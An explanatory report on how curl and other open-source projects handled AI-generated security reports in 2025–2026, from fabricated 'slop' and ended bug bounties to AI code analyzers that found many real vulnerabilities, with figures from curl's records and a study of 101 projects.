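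Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged other projects to adopt a policy similar to curl's. He argued that secrecy keeps maintainers from using their public testing systems or asking the wider community to review a fix. He conceded that a critical vulnerability left in public for months might help attackers, but curl still keeps critical ones private. He was writing when curl's policy was one day old, and he described his expectations as speculation.

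### Who followed curl?

Zcash, a cryptocurrency project, drew on curl's example. *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program* names Stenberg, quotes "death by a thousand slops" and recounts how curl ended its payments. It adds that the slop had largely disappeared a few months later, "after incentives changed". The figures from curl can't establish that ending the payments solved the problem, though readers could easily conclude that from this account.

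Stenberg said that several projects he had invited to join also took time off in July. He did not name them, so his account is the only evidence that they were following curl.

The maintainers of Log4j cited curl but responded differently. Their bounty programme received 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, then 50 in the next three. Perhaps one in 20 described a real issue, even a minor one. In the GitHub discussion *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, ppkarwasz linked to Stenberg's post about ending the bounty as an example of the same problem. He proposed quickly sorting reports into "serious" and "questionable", and letting the questionable ones wait for weeks or months if necessary. He would spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on these reports.

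Unlike curl, Log4j did not end its bug bounty. In *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Karwasz still listed the bounty among the project's security improvements, with 140 reports and ten CVEs since July 2024 across Log4j and two related projects. A time limit protects maintainers whatever the quality of the reports, but if someone misjudges a real vulnerability as questionable, it could wait for months.

HackerOne had hosted curl's programme and knew its problems well, but it gave a different reason from curl's when it paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty. According to CSO Online (2026), HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was finding more vulnerabilities, faster. The fund had spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and HackerOne wanted to reconsider that balance. The article's reporter, not HackerOne, brought up curl. The situation HackerOne described was closer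 to the flood of accurate reports that curl was facing by then than to the slop that had ended curl's bounty.

Google's reward programme for open-source software now requires stronger proof for some categories, according to a Google statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Examples include a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or a fix that the project has already accepted. The article says that the programme would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but the quoted statement doesn't include that ban or mention curl. Asking for an accepted fix saves Google's staff time, but the project's maintainers must review the fix first.

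TYPO3, a website-management system, ended its public bounty after exhausting its 2026 budget. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* explains that Apache stopped accepting reports through the bounty platform huntr.com because they seemed especially sloppy. It suggests that the closure of other bounties may have contributed to the surge in reports there. If so, some slop may be moving elsewhere when projects stop paying bounties.

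Larson's next proposal, which he credited to David Lord, who maintains the web framework Flask, was also independent of curl. In *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* (2026), Larson suggested limiting a first report to six sentences and an optional short reproducer. He said reporters should not assign a severity or call the behaviour a vulnerability. Maintainers could return reports that don't meet these limits with a standard reply asking the sender to amend them.

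The rules don't mention AI, so maintainers can send a report back without proving that a model wrote it. They work for accurate but long-winded reports as well as slop. They are also kinder to beginners than ridicule, and Larson advised making exceptions for people who seem to be acting in good faith. curl now similarly asks reporters to write briefly in their own "human voice", but it could not adopt Larson's rule on severity unchanged, because under its October policy reporters need at least a rough idea of how serious a flaw is to decide whether to disclose it in public.

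## What curl's record shows about AI's ability to find vulnerabilities

In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had never received a valid AI-assisted report. Google's Big Sleep team sent one on 11 August, five days before his FrOSCon keynote about slop. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research group, built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability and published it as CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg could not tell how much of the work people had done, and wrote that the exchange "felt very human".

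In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a security researcher new to the project, reported a flaw in curl's support for FTP with Kerberos, a login system. The flaw was real, but attackers couldn't reach it because the feature was already broken, so the curl team removed the feature and issued no CVE. Rogers then sent over 200 more suspected problems, most of which he had found with an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath, followed by further lists of 47 and 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI code analyzer, reported a vulnerability that the team confirmed and about twenty other suspected problems. Within weeks the team had over 400 suspected problems to examine.

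Rogers' first list led to about 50 fixes, or roughly one for every four suspected problems. The rest included some false positives and many minor points that the maintainers disputed or didn't think worth changing. The curl project already ran half a dozen conventional tools continuously and dealt with every warning they gave, so the new findings were problems those tools had missed. Most were small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables or memory leaks in rare situations, and few were vulnerabilities.

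Curl kept receiving slop during the same period. In his newsletter of 13 December 2025, Stenberg counted six reports that week. Two were clearly slop and one described a real problem. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Rogers and Fort were security researchers using specialised software, so their success doesn't show whether the tools or the people mattered more.

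### What the new tools can do

Conventional static analyzers search source code for known dangerous patterns. Fuzzers feed a program malformed input and wait for it to crash. Neither usually has a description of what the program is supposed to do, which is how both could miss a flaw in curl's code for TFTP, a simple protocol that sends a file in numbered blocks.

A TFTP client should remember the address and port that the server's first reply came from, and reject packets from anywhere else. curl instead updated the server's address whenever a packet arrived. An attacker could therefore send a packet with the next block number from another machine, and curl would accept its contents as part of the file and continue the transfer with that machine. The code is valid C and nothing crashes, so a reader has to know the rule to see the mistake. The AI code analyzer's report stated the rule correctly.

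Conventional analyzers also need to compile the program first. People can build curl for over 100 operating systems with many combinations of optional libraries, so no one can check every build this way. The new tools read the source without compiling it, which Stenberg thought was a main reason they found so much. They also compare comments with the code beneath them, although an outdated comment can lead to a false report. By May 2026 he had not seen any AI tool report a new type of vulnerability, only more examples of familiar ones.

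### More reports, and more of them real

By April 2026, the share of curl's security reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, about where it had been before AI-written reports became a problem. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate.

The confirmed rate alone understates how much the reports had improved. Stenberg wrote in his April post, *High-Quality Chaos*, that a significantly higher share of reports than before described ordinary bugs. In November he put that share at about 43% for the earlier part of 2026. Adding the confirmed vulnerabilities suggests that nearly 60% of reports identified something real, though the total is approximate because the two figures cover slightly different periods.

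In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 CVEs during the year. By 18 September, according to his newsletter, it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting. On 7 October he announced 22 pending vulnerabilities, and the release a week later fixed 24 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl 8.23.0*). This was a record for curl, in a release cycle two weeks shorter than usual. In November he counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, compared with 188 published in curl's entire history up to May.

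These numbers depend partly on how hard people search, and some of the flaws were old, so they do not mean that curl's code suddenly got worse. Aisle (2026) says its six finds in the June release included the oldest security issue anyone had reported in curl. It also credits Stenberg's May post about Anthropic's Mythos model with prompting a wave of research on curl. The post may have encouraged people to look, but reports had already doubled by April.

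Maintainers of other projects noticed the improvement too. Liu and colleagues cite Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux maintainer who had found slop funny, as observing a change to "real reports". In an informal poll in April, developers from projects including Firefox, Git, Django, Ruby and Wireshark told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. So did developers from Python and urllib3, where Larson had been triaging slop in 2024. Respondents chose whether to answer, so their replies show that the trend extended beyond curl but don't measure it.

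### The high-severity flaw

*A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS-Scanner, the company's scanning service, to find the most serious vulnerability in the October release. Stenberg presumed that the service used Anthropic's AI models. Tong reported the flaw on 15 September, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Curl enrolled in the service about six weeks after the report.

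CVE-2026-92392 is a use-after-free, a mistake in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. It affects uploads over HTTP/2, which carries several transfers over one connection. libcurl keeps a record, called a handle, of each transfer. In the attack, a malicious server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer while leaving the connection open. curl closes the transfer but keeps a pointer to its handle.

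The application then frees the handle's memory and tells libcurl to clean up. libcurl follows the leftover pointer, and data from the server ends up in the freed memory. During this process, curl sends a request that reveals where parts of the program are in memory. Operating systems randomise these locations to make attacks harder, so the server needs this information to prepare its data. That data replaces the address of a function, and when curl calls the function, it runs the attacker's code.

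A successful attack needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a sequence of memory allocations that varies between systems and applications. A crash is much more likely, so curl rated the flaw high rather than critical.

The attack resembles the one in evilginx's fake report of May 2025, which also described a malicious server corrupting curl's memory to run its own code. The details in both reports looked convincing, but only Tong's attack worked when someone tried it. Tong supplied a Docker image containing the software needed to reproduce the attack, and Stenberg called the report and the reproducer "awesome".

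### Two scans from Anthropic

curl has also published its verdicts on two scans run with Anthropic's technology. The earlier one used Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access, but it never arrived, so someone who already had access ran the scan for him. As Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described, the report reached curl on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed with one, of low severity. Three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug.

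The other scan was the batch of 45 claims that OSS-Scanner sent in November.

| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities claimed | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Other bugs, not claimed as vulnerabilities | About 20 | 23 |

OSS-Scanner had the lower confirmed rate, but 41 of its 45 claims identified a real defect, compared with two of five for Mythos. Of OSS-Scanner's other four claims, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong, describing curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and proposing a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

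Five claims are too few to establish a rate for Mythos. curl had also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability by November, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in May. The higher threshold explains only part of the gap, because AI tools still have trouble judging whether a bug would help an attacker, as do human reporters, Stenberg noted.

After the Mythos scan, Stenberg wrote that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found better or more advanced problems than earlier AI tools. But in the same post he wrote that AI code analyzers were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyzer, and warned that projects that didn't use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

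Stenberg's comparison had limits, some of which he acknowledged. Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easier bugs were gone by the time Mythos searched the code. curl is also one of the most heavily tested programs written in C. Mythos might find many more bugs in a neglected project, and Stenberg said he could judge only what it had found in curl.

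An AI tool's failure to find more vulnerabilities is weak evidence that a program is safe. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing further in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Aisle then scanned curl and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Three weeks after Stenberg's post, Tong reported the high-severity flaw. Unless it had entered the code in those three weeks, Mythos and Codex Security had both missed it.

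Fort has a commercial reason to make this comparison. Aisle sells its tool, provides it to curl and advertises what it finds there, and the AI company Cohere announced that it had acquired Aisle in November. But the curl project decides which findings become CVEs, so this interest casts more doubt on Aisle's comparisons with rivals than on its CVE total. A fair comparison would give each tool the same code, budget and human help.

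In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. Aisle says these include 18 of the October vulnerabilities, although the most serious October vulnerability came from Anthropic. Stenberg praised the accuracy of Aisle's findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. Rogers now works at Aisle, and by September he ranked fourth that year in the number of code changes made to curl. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September, Aisle also sent curl 160 issues that month that it had already identified as ordinary bugs. The curl team agreed that most were genuine and could fix them at its own pace. If OSS-Scanner had also sorted its findings, the team would not have had to assess 36 ordinary bugs as possible vulnerabilities.

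### Evidence from 101 projects

*Copilot or Culprit?*, the study of 120,918 bug reports, shows how AI-assisted reports fared in other projects. Liu and colleagues randomly chose 100 popular GitHub projects that met their criteria, added the Linux kernel, and collected reports from January 2024 to September 2026. They used one language model to label each report for signs of AI use and for the maintainers' verdict. A different model then relabelled every report, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. Any mistake that both models made could have gone unnoticed.

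The researchers identified 3,000 reports that involved AI. Among those that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. But the share without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers settle the easy cases first, the improvement could look larger than it is.

AI-involved reports as a whole were about as valid as others, but maintainers confirmed a smaller share of the reports of bugs that AI had discovered, mainly because 62% of those had no clear verdict. Fewer than one in five received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. curl's practice of investigating every claim is therefore unusual, at least compared with how these projects handle public bug reports.

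Using AI to reproduce a problem was associated with 2.25 times the odds of the report being judged valid, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as project and date. This doesn't prove that making a reproducer improves a report, because careful reporters may be more likely to make one. The association does fit Stenberg's experience. He says that making a good reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, and that AI tools now often produce one with "a prompt or two".

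Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 AI-generated reproducers, or 23.53%. The difference from other reproducers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rate is uncertain because the sample is so small. The figure also covers nearly three years in which the models changed a great deal.

Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of their own about bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. People reran the reproducers and reviewed each claim before submission. Maintainers accepted 37 reports and rejected two, and most of the others had no clear verdict. These reports were probably easier to confirm than claims based on reading code, because fuzzing usually produces a crash that others can repeat. They still show that checking reports before submission can keep false ones rare.

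### Why accurate reports can cost more

The team is done with a false report once it has explained why the report is wrong, but a real vulnerability needs a patch, a severity rating and an advisory, and someone has to work out when the flaw entered the code. The team also had to apply the October fixes to three older versions of curl that the project maintains, which took 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October.

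In July 2025, curl was receiving two reports a week and confirming 5% of them, which meant one real vulnerability every ten weeks. One report a day at a 15% confirmed rate means about one a week. The 81 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed by mid-November 2026 average nearly two a week, even though it accepted no reports that July.

Higher quality did not reduce the time spent on failed reports either. If each one took three or four people 30 minutes, failed reports used about three to four hours of the team's combined time a week in July 2025. At one report a day and a 15% confirmed rate, they would take nine to twelve hours a week. The team would spend less time on failed reports for each real vulnerability, but more overall.

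Some accurate reports also do little for users. Stenberg complained in October 2026 that AI tools kept finding flaws that required odd combinations of libcurl's options, which no real application was likely to use. If curl issues a CVE for such a flaw, companies have to deal with it as well. None of the bugs in the OSS-Scanner batch came from a user who had run into a problem. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

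Unlike time spent on a false report, time spent fixing a real flaw improves curl. But maintainers can stop thinking about a false report once they have closed it. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that a growing list of unresolved security problems takes a mental toll, and that the team felt obliged to fix them because it was proud of its work.

### What counts as slop

Some opponents of AI told Stenberg to "ignore the slop", meaning anything made with AI. Stenberg replied that curl would leave users exposed if it ignored a real vulnerability because AI had found it. Some of curl's maintainers also sell support, so they have contracts to honour.

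The critics' objections to AI apply whether or not a report is accurate. Stenberg himself acknowledged in 2025 that AI's environmental impact and its use of other people's work raised moral questions. A person can consider a tool unethical and still accept that it has found a real flaw, but that position is harder to express when "slop" can mean either false content or anything made with AI.

The definition of slop also determines what curl's history seems to show. Stenberg said that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent. If they all count as slop, curl had more of it than ever, but it had very little left if slop means false or misleading content.

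The OSS-Scanner findings are harder to classify under the narrower definition. The 36 ordinary bugs were real but wrongly reported as vulnerabilities. Stenberg called those reports high in quality and "way too eager", and didn't call them slop. A maintainer with less time might judge them more harshly, since someone still had to establish that each bug wasn't a vulnerability.

In October 2026, many users still believed that curl suffered from invented reports. "We really don't," Stenberg wrote to them. Good reports had replaced the invented ones, and he called their large number a "much harder" challenge.
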